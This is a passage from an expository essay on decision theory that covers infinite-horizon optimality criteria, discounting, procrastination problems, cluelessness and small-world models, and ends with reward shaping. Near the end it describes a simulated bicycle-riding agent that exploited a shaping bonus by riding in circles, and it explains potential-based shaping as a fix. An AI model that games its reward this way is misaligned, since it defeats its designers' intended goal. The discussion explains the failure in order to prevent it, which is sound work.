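Under *overtaking*, one history is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. An agent following this rule accepts the offer, and the loss of a million also counts. The rule doesn't rank two histories if the lead keeps changing. For example, an option might give a reward of 1, followed by rewards that alternate between −2 and 2. Its running total alternates between 1 and −1, so it never stays above or below the 0 that the agent gets by declining.

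A policy is *Blackwell optimal*, after the statistician David Blackwell, if it is best for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. Such a policy always exists in problems with finitely many states and actions. The alternating option is worth (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is positive for every γ below 1, so a Blackwell-optimal agent takes it. The agent would also give up a reward of a million now to receive 1 at every later step, because the trade is worthwhile for all discount factors above about 0.999999. An agent that expects to last only a thousand steps would expect to lose by this trade.

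| Offer | Discounting at 0.99 | Long-run average | Overtaking | Blackwell optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 100 now, get 1 at every later step | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Lose 100 once | Refuse | Indifferent | Refuse | Refuse |
| Get 1, then alternately lose 2 and get 2 | Accept | Indifferent | No answer | Accept |

Arthur Veinott proposed averaging the running totals, which settles the last case. The averages are 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5 and so on. They approach 0, so the agent is indifferent. Lippman (1969) showed in *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming* that, with finitely many states and actions, a policy is best by this kind of standard exactly when its shortfall from the best discounted value shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1. According to Flynn, in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, Veinott's approach and Blackwell's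 are no longer equivalent when the state space is infinite.

### What can justify a discount factor?

A discount factor can represent a constant chance that the process will end. In *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) derive this interpretation for an agent that tries to reach a target before it meets disaster.

This works only if the agent knows the risk that the process will end. Suppose the risk is either 10% per step or zero, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The chance that the process is still running after n steps is 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.5, which never falls below one half. With a reward of 1 at every step, the expected total is then infinite again.

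The agent must also be unable to change the risk. Otherwise the risk belongs in the model, and it matters which reward counts as zero. Chatterjee and colleagues mention air traffic control as an application, where an aircraft has to reach its destination without a collision. If arriving earns 1, crashing earns −1 and each step in the air earns 0, the best policy maximises the chance of arriving. Adding 1 to every reward makes arriving worth 2, crashing worth 0 and each step in the air worth 1, so the best policy becomes staying in the air as long as possible. If the agent couldn't affect when the process ended, adding 1 to every reward wouldn't change which policy is best.

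Another possible justification for discounting is that the agent cares less about later rewards. This may be true of some people, but Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later utility was ethically indefensible. Strotz's examples of people who change their minds support a constant discount factor, but they don't rebut Ramsey's objection, because a factor of 1, which means no discounting, is constant too.

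Many models include a discount factor only so that the sums converge. The exact factor then shouldn't affect the decision, but sometimes it does. In the earlier example with a healthy and a sick state, the best policy at γ = 0.8 was to party when healthy and relax when sick. For any γ above about 0.968, it is better to relax in both states, which gives a long-run average reward of 6.36 per step instead of 6.25. Someone who picked 0.8 for convenience would therefore choose the wrong policy for a patient agent.

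### A button that can always wait

Planning without a discount factor creates another problem. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 if it never does, and it can press on any of infinitely many days. Until it presses, its state has value 1, because it can still press. If it waits a day, its state will still have value 1, so waiting seems to lose nothing, but an agent that waits every day gets 0.

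The Bellman equation doesn't reveal the mistake. Without discounting, it becomes

V = max(1, V)

where 1 is the value of pressing and V is the value of waiting. V = 1 is a solution, but so is V = 5 or any other number above 1. The true value is the smallest solution, and even then pressing and waiting are tied. Samuel's checkers program had the same trouble when every move led to a position it had saved as a win. According to *Positive Dynamic Programming* (2024), Blackwell gave an example showing that results for discounted problems do not generally carry over to undiscounted problems with non-negative rewards.

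Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out what such policies lack in their book *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, later restated their ideas in standard probability theory. Take the utility the agent has collected after n steps and add the value of the state it has reached. On average this sum never rises, because a state's value already includes the best the agent can do from there. A policy is *thrifty* if the sum never falls on average either. For a thrifty policy and any n,

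value at the start = expected utility collected in n steps + expected value of the state after n steps

As n grows, the first term on the right approaches the value the policy achieves. This value therefore falls short of the starting value by the limit of the last term. If that limit is 0, the policy is also *equalizing*, which means it eventually achieves the value it has preserved.

Always waiting is thrifty, but the last term stays at 1 because the agent never collects anything. Pressing with probability 0.1 each day is also thrifty, and its last term, 0.9ⁿ, goes to 0, so this policy is as good as pressing at once. *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Karatzas and Sudderth, 2010) states that, under very general conditions, a plan is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalizing.

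With discounting, the last term includes a factor of γⁿ, so it tends to 0 if the values stay below some fixed limit, but it may not if they keep growing. Suppose a saver has 100 and a discount factor of 0.95, and gets utility equal to the amount spent. If the savings grow by a factor of 1/0.95 each year, or about 5.3%, their discounted value is always 100. Saving for one more year never seems to make the saver worse off, but a saver who never spends gets 0. Economists exclude such plans with a transversality condition, which *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes as preventing policies that defer consumption indefinitely. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the discounted remaining value always tends to 0 along a plan that attains a finite best value.

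An agent that puts off pressing the button forever never presses it. This problem doesn't arise for an agent that only wants to avoid something, because putting an outcome off forever is the same as avoiding it. *On Periodic and Aperiodic Optimal Strategies in Solvency Games* (2026) considers a gambler who wants to minimise the chance of ever going broke. Any strategy that makes a risk-minimising choice at every level of wealth is optimal for this gambler.

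Chatterjee and colleagues prove that an agent trying to reach a target need only choose a value-maximising action in every state. But they assume that the process eventually reaches either the target or an unsafe state under every policy. An agent that always waits reaches neither, so their theorem doesn't cover the button.

### When later is always better

The button problem has many optimal policies, but some endless problems have none. The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal person with a bottle of wine that keeps getting better. Whenever she opens it, she would have done better to wait longer, but if she never opens it, she gets no wine. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an undiscounted example with the same structure, in which an agent that first acts on day t gets 1 − 1/t.

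The value of the unopened bottle is 1 on every day, because the owner can get as close to 1 as she likes. Opening it on day t gives up 1/t of that value. The only thrifty policy is therefore never to open it, but that policy is worth 0, so no policy is both thrifty and equalizing. She has to decide how much loss to accept. If she opens the bottle on day 100, she loses only 0.01. Sudderth gives conditions for a policy to come within a chosen margin of the best value, a problem Dubins and Savage had not considered.

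Discounting gives the wine a best date, but the date depends on the factor. At γ = 0.99, days 10 and 11 are equally good and better than any other. At γ = 0.9999, days 100 and 101 are best. The date keeps moving later as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal. (The state has to include the day, so this problem has infinitely many states.)

In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discussed a case in which every choice has a clear answer. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one by one. Each slice makes her slightly better off, but if she eats infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, which is far worse. Whatever she does about the other slices, she is better off eating the one in front of her, because one slice can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. If she follows this reasoning every time, she loses Eden. Arntzenius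 and his co-authors conclude that perfectly rational agents can need binding commitments to avoid such losses. Eve could, for example, bind herself in advance to stop after a thousand slices. She needs such a commitment even though her preferences never change, unlike Odysseus, who needed the ropes because the song would change what he wanted.

### Utilities that no finite look-ahead can approximate

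An agent can approximate the utility of an endless history by looking a finite distance ahead only if later differences matter less and less. Such a utility is called *continuous*, meaning that for any margin of error, two histories that agree for long enough have utilities within that margin of each other. Discounted sums are continuous if the rewards stay within fixed limits. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the utilities of two histories that agree for the first 917 steps differ by less than 0.01. The button's utility is not continuous, because however long the agent has waited, its history could still end up worth 1 or 0.

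Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, uses this in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* to argue against the view that a rational agent's utility is a computable function of complete physical descriptions of the world. In his version of the button problem, the agent gets 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. A program could read the history day by day and return 10 when it found a press. But if the agent never pressed, the program would read forever, because no finite number of days can show that a press will never come. A program that computes a utility must answer after reading finitely many days, so a computable utility must be continuous. This one isn't, so the view rules it out, even though it looks like a simple preference.

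Demski prefers a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns probabilities and values directly to events, such as "I eventually press the button". The agent only has to keep these numbers consistent, without first evaluating complete worlds. For example, if two events can't both happen, the value of "one or the other" must be the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities.

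Suppose pressing is worth 10 on any day and never pressing is worth −10. An agent gives probability 1/4 to pressing on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing. Its expected utility starts at 0. After three days of waiting, the probability that it will ever press has fallen to 1/9, and its expected utility is −7.8. Pressing now guarantees 10, so the agent should press now if it has any doubt that it will press later.

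Demski admits that a consistent agent may still procrastinate forever if waiting has a real benefit. Suppose the agent earns a bonus of 1 for waiting on the first day, 1/2 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, for a total of 2 if it waits forever. An agent that is always certain it will press the button on some later day, without knowing which, waits every day. It earns 2 in bonuses but loses 10 for never pressing, so it ends up with −8. Its beliefs are consistent, and it never sees anything that refutes them. Demski's preferred theory of belief, logical induction, doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn whether it will ever stop procrastinating.

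A reviewer of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* doubts that we need discontinuous utilities. The reviewer also objects that the agent's calculations can be impossible even in the Jeffrey-Bolker framework. Suppose the agent picks a random program at the start and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate a given day, but the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, which no algorithm can compute. Demski answers that he wants to allow as many consistent preferences as possible, so that he doesn't rule out some that people have.

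Another commenter suggests modelling only two possible worlds, one where the agent eventually presses the button and one where it never does, which makes the utility trivial to compute. Demski replies that the agent can't observe which of these worlds it is in, only whether it has pressed the button on a given day. The suggestion does keep the utility function computable, but the agent still needs the probability that it will ever press the button, which is just as hard to find in the Jeffrey-Bolker framework. Demski also concedes that he offered a possibly more useful alternative to one particular view and didn't make a strong case against utility functions in general.

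### When a prediction breaks off

Wyeth and Hutter keep utility functions but require them to be continuous. They extend AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every environment that a program can describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. They replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories and show that an optimal policy still exists.

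To use such a utility, the agent needs probabilities for complete histories, but some of AIXI's hypotheses don't provide them. A program may predict the first few observations and then run forever without predicting another, and no algorithm can exclude all such programs. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than 1, such as 0.8.

The missing 0.2 could be the chance that the agent dies at that point. The utility function then also has to cover finite histories. If utility comes from rewards, a finite history is usually assigned the total reward so far, as if the agent received 0 at every later step. An agent whose rewards were all negative would therefore prefer to die, so whether death is bad depends on which reward counts as zero, as it did for the aircraft.

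The missing 0.2 could also represent ignorance, since it might belong to any continuation. The agent then has a set of probability distributions instead of one, which is an example of imprecise probability. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which in this setting equals the policy's lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set.

The two readings can lead to opposite choices in one of their examples. Each day, the agent takes either a safe action that gives a reward of 1 or a risky one that gives 2. Each time it takes the risky action, there is a 50% chance that the prediction breaks off before the agent receives the reward. Day t has a weight of 1/2ᵗ. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If a break means death, always taking the risky action is worth only 2/3. If a break means ignorance, the worst possible continuation still gives a reward of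 1 a day, because this environment has no lower reward. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take the risk. If 0 were a possible reward, the worst continuation would give no reward, and the risky policy would be worth 2/3 under both readings.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, but the worst-case approach makes values easier to approximate. If programs can approximate the utility and the probabilities from below, they can also approximate the best achievable value from below. This can fail if we treat the missing probability as a chance of death and rewards may be negative.

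Wyeth and Hutter also state that utilities of this kind are continuous, but their example of an ever-growing payoff contradicts this. A program can approximate that payoff from below by returning 0 until it finds the first action, on day t, and then returning 1 − 1/t. Yet the payoff is discontinuous, and the agent has no optimal policy because no policy attains the best value, 1, even though a program can approximate that value arbitrarily closely.

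## Can a state be valued when most of its consequences cannot be foreseen?

Wyeth and Hutter's agent considers every environment that a program can describe, while real agents use models that leave almost everything out. The harbour example stops when the voyage ends, but the voyage may later affect whom the captain marries and what happens to their grandchildren. The utility of 10 assigned to the good voyage has to account for all these later effects, even though the example leaves them out.

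### Small worlds

The American statistician Leonard Savage developed the standard theory of expected utility for agents that supply their own probabilities. He summed up its approach with the proverb "look before you leap", and the opposite approach with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* uses these proverbs to distinguish small worlds, where an agent can always consider the consequences before it acts, from large worlds, where it can't settle some decisions until they arise. Savage thought it "ridiculous" and "preposterous" to treat every world as small.

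Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, illustrates how a consequence that a small model treats as certain is a gamble in a larger one. In his example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep his money. The simplest analysis treats these as three certain enjoyments, but their utility depends on later events. The convertible is fragile, and makes up for this only if Jones manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm. He would want neither car if an illness in the family were about to use up his savings, and he would gladly buy one if he expected high inflation. The utility of each consequence is therefore already a forecast of what will follow, which makes it a value in the sense of the first section.

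Savage asked when a small model agrees with the "grand world", an imaginary model that includes everything. For the two to agree, the utility of each consequence in the small model must equal its expected utility in the grand world, and the probabilities must be the same in both. He found, to his surprise, that the utilities always match if the agent's choices in the small model satisfy his axioms, but the probabilities may still differ.

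For example, suppose Jones thinks a hot summer and a cool one are equally likely. A convertible is worth 3 to him in a hot summer and 1 in a cool one, so it is worth 2 on average. A bet that pays a convertible if the summer is hot is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, or 75% of the convertible's average worth. A bet that pays one if the summer is cool is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, or 25%. Someone who assumed the convertible was worth the same in either summer would conclude from these bets that Jones gives a hot summer a probability of 0.75.

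Savage's condition rules this out. For any two prizes f and f′ and any event B in the small model, it requires

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′)

In other words, learning that B has happened must not change how much better one prize is than the other, on average.

Savage was dissatisfied with this condition because checking it seems to require the grand world, which the small model was supposed to replace. Two prizes whose worth never varied would be enough for a test, but nobody can identify such a prize without considering everything that might affect it. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice. In an ordinary lottery for a car, the ticket numbers have no bearing on what the car is worth. But he could not say in general why such cases are safe, and he saw that as a reason for caution.

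Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, concludes that Savage's theory holds only in small worlds. Its axioms require an agent's choices to be consistent, but don't require its beliefs to be accurate. According to Binmore, Savage valued consistency as a way of testing gut feelings. The agent asks what it would believe after each thing it might learn, looks for contradictions, and revises its judgements until none are left. Savage did this himself when Allais showed him that his answers to Allais's problems were inconsistent. In a large world, an agent can't go through everything it might learn, so it can't finish the process that would justify its probabilities.

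Binmore keeps the theory but rejects the claim that it is the one rational way to decide in every situation. He counts games as small worlds almost by definition. That is true of their rules, but a chess player can't examine every position in advance, so chess is a large world for the player by the test of looking before one leaps.

### When can an agent ignore what it hasn't thought of?

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give two conditions that together make a small model adequate. They compare an agent that is aware of only some facts and choices with an observer who is aware of all of them. The first condition is that the utility of everything can be written as

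u = u₁ + u₂ + k × u₁ × u₂

where u₁ comes from what the agent considers, u₂ comes from what it overlooks, and k is a constant. (They also require 1 + ku₁ and 1 + ku₂ to be positive.) The second condition is that the events the agent considers are independent of the events it overlooks. If both hold, the best choice in the small model is part of the best overall plan. If k = 0, utilities simply add up, and the second condition is unnecessary.

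Suppose each $10,000 a homeowner loses doubles the gap between her utility and the highest possible utility (a case with k = −1), and she wants to keep the average gap as small as possible. A flood has a probability of 0.2 and would cost her $10,000, while full insurance costs $3,000. Without insurance, the average gap is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 times its present size. With insurance, it is 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23 times its present size, so she should not insure.

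Now suppose she has overlooked a 20% chance that her savings will lose $10,000. If this has nothing to do with floods, it multiplies both figures by 1.2, and her decision is still right. But if her savings are in a local firm that would fail in the same flood, the figures become

without insurance: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.60
with insurance: 1.23 × 1.2 = 1.48

and she should insure. The difficulty is that she can't check whether something she has never thought of is independent of floods. Grant and Quiggin's conditions explain why a small model works when it does, but like Savage's condition, they are hard to apply from inside the model.

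### The argument from unforeseeable effects

Moral philosophers have a related argument against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. James Lenman published an influential version in 2000. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has any idea what the long-term effects of an action will be.
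2. If consequentialism is true, these effects determine what people ought to do.
3. An adequate moral theory can't give people reasons that they have no way of knowing.

Consequentialism is therefore an inadequate moral theory. In one of Lenman's examples, a doctor saves a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, tried to answer this kind of worry in 1973 by assuming that remote effects fade like ripples on a pond. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), explains why they don't. If you help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay other people's journeys. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, whose life changes which other children are born later. The number of people affected grows with each generation.

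The good and bad effects also do not cancel out in reality. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1. Their sum will typically be about 80 away from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. If the act also has a foreseen benefit of 1, it will turn out better than doing nothing only 50.4% of the time. Greaves therefore accepts that we can almost never be confident which of two acts will actually have the better consequences.

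An agent can still compare expected values. Norcross (1990), in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, imagines a dictator who lets a visitor decide whether a prisoner, Smith, lives or dies. A secret coin toss determines whether a second prisoner, Jones, shares Smith's fate or gets the opposite one. The expected number of survivors is 1.5 if the visitor chooses life for Smith and 0.5 if the visitor chooses death. Adding a third prisoner, Wilson, with his own coin toss raises these numbers to 2 and 1. There is now a 1 in 4 chance that Jones and Wilson both get the opposite of Smith's fate, in which case choosing life for Smith saves fewer people, but it is still clearly the right choice. Norcross argues that the same is true with seven million more prisoners. The visitor then has almost no idea which choice will save more people, yet choosing life for Smith still raises the expected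 number of survivors by one.

Greaves applies this reasoning to unforeseeable effects in general. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator centuries from now, but for every story in which it does, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If the agent gives the two stories in each pair the same probability, they don't affect the difference in expected value between the two acts.

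Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no evidence to choose between them. The principle can give contradictory answers. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf and we know nothing about the colours of the books, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of 1/2, but dividing them into ten colours gives it 1/10. Greaves replies that the principle is reasonable in a restricted form. It would be absurd to be 90% sure, for no reason, that the dictator will result from helping the old lady rather than ignoring her. This seems right, because each story in which helping her leads to the dictator has a counterpart in which ignoring her does, so there is only one natural way to divide the possibilities.

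Chappell also rejects Lenman's third premise. Suppose the fate of the world depends on whether you pull a lever to the left or the right, and you can't find out which direction is safe. You can't use any theory to work out which way to pull it, but it doesn't follow that the fate of the world is unimportant. This is a good defence of a moral theory, but it doesn't help an agent that needs a number for each direction. In this case, symmetry suggests giving both the same number.

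### When the evidence points both ways

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple" cluelessness. In "complex" cluelessness, by contrast, we have some reason to think an act will make the distant future better, some reason to think it will make it worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is paying for bed nets that protect people from malaria. If preventing child deaths leads to a lasting increase in population, there are arguments that this would be good for later generations and arguments that it would be bad. Because these arguments differ from each other, we can't pair each one with an equally plausible opposite.

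Suppose the nets have a near-term benefit of 100. Their long-run effect on population is worth +10,000 if a larger population is good, and −10,000 if it is bad. The money could instead go to a hospice, with a benefit of 60 and, for simplicity, no long-term effects.

| Probability that a larger population is good | Value of the nets | Value of the hospice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 100 + 200 = 300 | 60 |
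| 0.49 | 100 − 200 = −100 | 60 |

The ranking reverses at a probability of 0.498. Nobody has good enough evidence about future populations to distinguish 0.51 from 0.49, so the choice depends on a difference the agent can't justify.

Chappell replies that reasons we can't assess shouldn't guide us, so we should keep the visible benefit of 100 until a sceptic shows how to revise it. But leaving out the long-term effect gives the same values as assuming the probability is exactly 0.5, and the evidence supports 0.5 no better than 0.49.

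Complex cases may be common. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, argue that even getting up early is one. It may make you more productive, and there are reasons to think this could affect the future in various ways, so exact symmetry would be a remarkable coincidence. Greaves also mentions decisions about how much to spend on clothes and whether to give up caffeine. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than she believes.

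### Three responses

One response is to stop demanding a single probability. The agent instead keeps a set of probability assignments, all of which fit its evidence. If the probability that a larger population is good could be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, the nets are worth anything from −900 to 1,100. This describes the agent's ignorance more honestly, but it then needs a rule for choosing:

- If an option is permissible whenever *some* probability in the set makes it best, both the nets and the hospice are permissible.
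- If an option is permissible only when *every* probability in the set makes it best, neither is permissible.
- If the agent takes a weighted average of the best and worst values, it chooses the nets when the weight on the best value is above 0.48.

Thorstad and Mogensen object to all three. The first rule would also let you spend the day poisoning pigeons in the park instead of going to work, since almost any act is best under some assignment. The second rule leaves ordinary choices with no permissible option. The third considers only the extremes, which for the distant future are astronomically good and bad. A fourth proposal calls an option permissible if every assignment makes it best, impermissible if none does, and indeterminate otherwise. It avoids those mistakes by giving no answer in most cases.

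An imprecise agent has trouble comparing two acts only when their long-term effects differ. If a second brand of net saves just as many people as the first but breaks more often and causes some inconvenience, the long-term effects are the same, and the first brand is better at every probability in the set.

Thorstad and Mogensen respond by asking how an agent should decide what to do, rather than which act is best. They give three examples. Someone with a billion dollars to donate should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of long-term effects. Someone with $500 should let a larger organisation decide or, failing that, use a rough model. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should think briefly about the next few hours.

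Part of their argument is that detailed thought takes time, which is worth spending only when the stakes are high. They also argue that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complicated one, using a result from statistics:

expected error of a prediction = irreducible error + bias² + variance

A model's expected squared error comes partly from bias, its tendency to be wrong in one direction, and partly from variance, how much its predictions would change if it were fitted to different data. Suppose you want to predict how many miles a car will last. Adding the driver's weight to the model may reduce its bias a little, but it also lets the model fit chance patterns in the data, so its predictions often get worse. Models of the distant future need many such inputs, and most of these are guesses.

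The correction for the optimizer's curse leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose the long-term effects of some kind of act average 0, with a standard deviation of 100. An agent estimates one act's effect at +200, but the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1,000. The corrected estimate is 200 × 100²/(100² + 1,000²), or about 2, so the agent loses very little by ignoring the effect.

This works only if the agent knows how much long-term effects vary. Thorstad and Mogensen point out that we can't test models of the long-term effects of getting up early, because nobody has observed those effects. But for the same reason, we can't test whether a short-term rule is a good guide to total value. Their verdicts about the three examples are plausible, and an agent can act on them, but it can't use them to work out what the nets are worth.

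The third response is to estimate how long an effect will last. Christian Tarsney has developed models in which later events may wipe out the difference an act makes, so the chance that the effect persists falls with time. In the simplest case, an effect is worth 1 a year and has the same chance r of being wiped out each year. Its expected total is then

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

This amounts to a discount factor of 1 − r, as does a constant chance that the process ends. If r is 0.01%, the total is 10,000, as in the example of the nets. If r is 1%, the total is 100. The nets are then worth between 90 and 110 for any probability from 0.45 to 0.55 that a larger population is good, so they are always worth more than the hospice, and the agent no longer needs to know that probability exactly.

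In effect, this restores Smart's assumption that an act's effects fade like ripples on a pond, but applies it to expected effects rather than actual ones. It is compatible with Greaves's point that an act keeps changing who is born. Those changes cancel in expectation, and as they accumulate, the agent can no longer predict what becomes of the particular effect that was foreseeable at first.

However, the answer depends heavily on r. If r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the expected total is (100 + 10,000)/2 = 5,050, and the nets beat the hospice only if the probability is above 0.496. An agent that can't rule out very lasting effects therefore gains little from assuming that effects fade. If the yearly effect grows over time, for example because the population does, the total may be infinite. Persistence also affects only the size of the long-term effect, not whether it is good or bad.

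### Leaving room for surprises

An agent may also face possibilities that its model doesn't contain. Hammond calls a decision tree "enlivened" when it grows in ways the agent couldn't fully model beforehand. For example, Circe's advice added a branch to Odysseus's tree for being enchanted by the Sirens, and then another for hearing their song while tied to the mast.

An agent can't plan for a surprise that it doesn't know is possible, and if it could describe the surprise completely, it would just have a larger tree. Hammond considers the case in between, where the agent knows that its model may be incomplete. It inserts a new node on a branch, from which either things go on as expected or something unmodelled happens. If the surprise has probability η, the value at that node is

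(1 − η) × (value of the expected continuation) + η × (value of the surprise)

The agent can't work out what follows a surprise, so it ends that branch of the tree there and uses a rough estimate of the value, as it does when a search has to stop early.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that something it hasn't thought of will happen at the harbour, and puts a rough value of −20 on it. The harbour is then worth

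0.9 × 8.2 + 0.1 × (−20) = 5.38

so the agent should take the safe post, which is worth 6. With a rough value above −13.8, it should still go to the harbour. If the post is just as open to surprises, with the same probability and rough value, they add the same amount to both options and the harbour wins again. An agent should therefore ask which option is *more* exposed to surprises, a question it may be able to answer without knowing what they are. A port full of strangers is probably more exposed than a desk.

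Hammond also recommends revising the tree before every decision. He contrasts this with an agent that ignores possible problems until they arise, and so switches abruptly from one model to the next with too much confidence in each.

In an enlivened tree, the probabilities of the original possibilities keep their proportions if the surprise doesn't happen. At the harbour, good weather, bad weather and a surprise would have probabilities of 0.63, 0.27 and 0.1, which keeps the first two in the ratio 7 to 3. This principle, called reverse Bayesianism, seems too strict for some discoveries. If the agent realises that the harbour master may have been inventing the forecasts, it should also reconsider the 0.7. Binmore similarly argues that, in a large world, a new discovery may reasonably lead an agent to change its mind about which of two events is more likely.

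Hammond leaves η and the value of the surprise to the agent's judgement, as he does with the estimates in any shortened tree. These numbers are harder to justify than a chess program's evaluations, because the program can play out the missing part of the game, while nobody can simulate an event they can't describe. Agents that agree about everything in the model can therefore still disagree about the harbour.

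### Experiences whose worth nobody can know beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes decisions where the utility of the outcome itself is unknown. Becoming a parent, finding a new faith, emigrating and fighting in a war can all be what Paul calls transformative experiences, which teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about most. In a passage that Hammond quotes, Paul argues that standard decision models fail in these cases because we can't know beforehand what the outcomes would be worth to us.

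Hammond replies that these decisions also involve an enlivened tree. The agent can add a branch for the new experience, give it a rough value, and choose as usual. But this doesn't answer Paul's question of where that value should come from.

Someone deciding whether to have children can ask people who already have them. Suppose this person values a life without children at 6, and similar people who became parents value their own lives at 9. The parents' reports help with the first part of the problem, since parents know what the experience is like. The reports help less with the second part, because they reflect the preferences people have after becoming parents. By the person's current preferences, the same life might be worth only 4. The person has to decide which preferences should count, the current ones or the ones they would have as a parent, much like a sailor deciding whether to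 hear the Sirens. But the sailor knew that he didn't want to die on the island, while someone who has never been a parent may not know whether 4 is even roughly right.

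## Can final goals be recovered from judgements of how good a state is?

When people say how good a situation is, they usually report its value, not its utility. Their judgement mixes what they want with what they believe will follow. This is harmless if we only want to choose between situations as they would, but it causes trouble if we use the judgement to specify a utility. An agent that maximises that utility will try to stay in situations that seem likely to lead to what the person wants, instead of bringing it about.

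*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. Her choice fits two explanations. She may like the taste of vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

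### Counting the same future twice

Suppose an agent holds a key. At each step it can open a door, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the problem, or wait, which gives 0 and leaves it holding the key. Holding the key is worth 10, because the agent can open the door at once.

Now suppose the designer asks people how good it is to hold the key and adds a fraction a of their answer to the reward. Every step that begins with the key in hand then earns an extra 10a. Opening the door at once is worth 10 + 10a, and waiting forever is worth 10a/(1 − γ). Waiting is better if

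a > (1 − γ)/γ

With a discount factor of 0.9, this happens once a exceeds 0.11. With 0.99, it happens once a exceeds about 0.01, so a more patient agent is easier to mislead. Putting a better prize behind the door wouldn't help, because the size of the prize cancels out.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Klassen (2016) simplifies the problem in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step towards the goal also gives a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together give (3 − 1) − 1 = 1. Without discounting, riding back and forth forever therefore gives more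 total reward than reaching the goal.

### A safe way to add a judgement of value

The bicycle's problem disappears if a step back also takes away the bonus. A step forward and a step back then cost 2 in total, as they did before anyone added a bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. Choose any potential Φ, which gives each state a number, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

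γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding potential-based bonuses to the reward never changes which policies are best. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once. If the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to 0 as T grows, so every policy starting from s₀ loses the same amount, Φ(s₀).

In the key example with γ = 0.9, let the potential be 10 for holding the key and 0 for the end. Opening the door now earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and waiting earns 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 at each step, for a discounted total of −10 if it goes on forever. The values of both policies have fallen by 10, so opening is still better by 10.

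The end's potential matters here. If it were −20, opening would earn 10 − 18 − 10 = −18, and the agent would rather wait. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that problems with an end need an extra condition on this potential, usually met by setting it to 0 at every end. The paper also corrects a common description of the theorem by explaining that some steps around a loop may still earn a positive bonus, although no policy can gain by going round.

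Apart from rescaling the reward, only bonuses of this form are safe in every environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may be able to use others.

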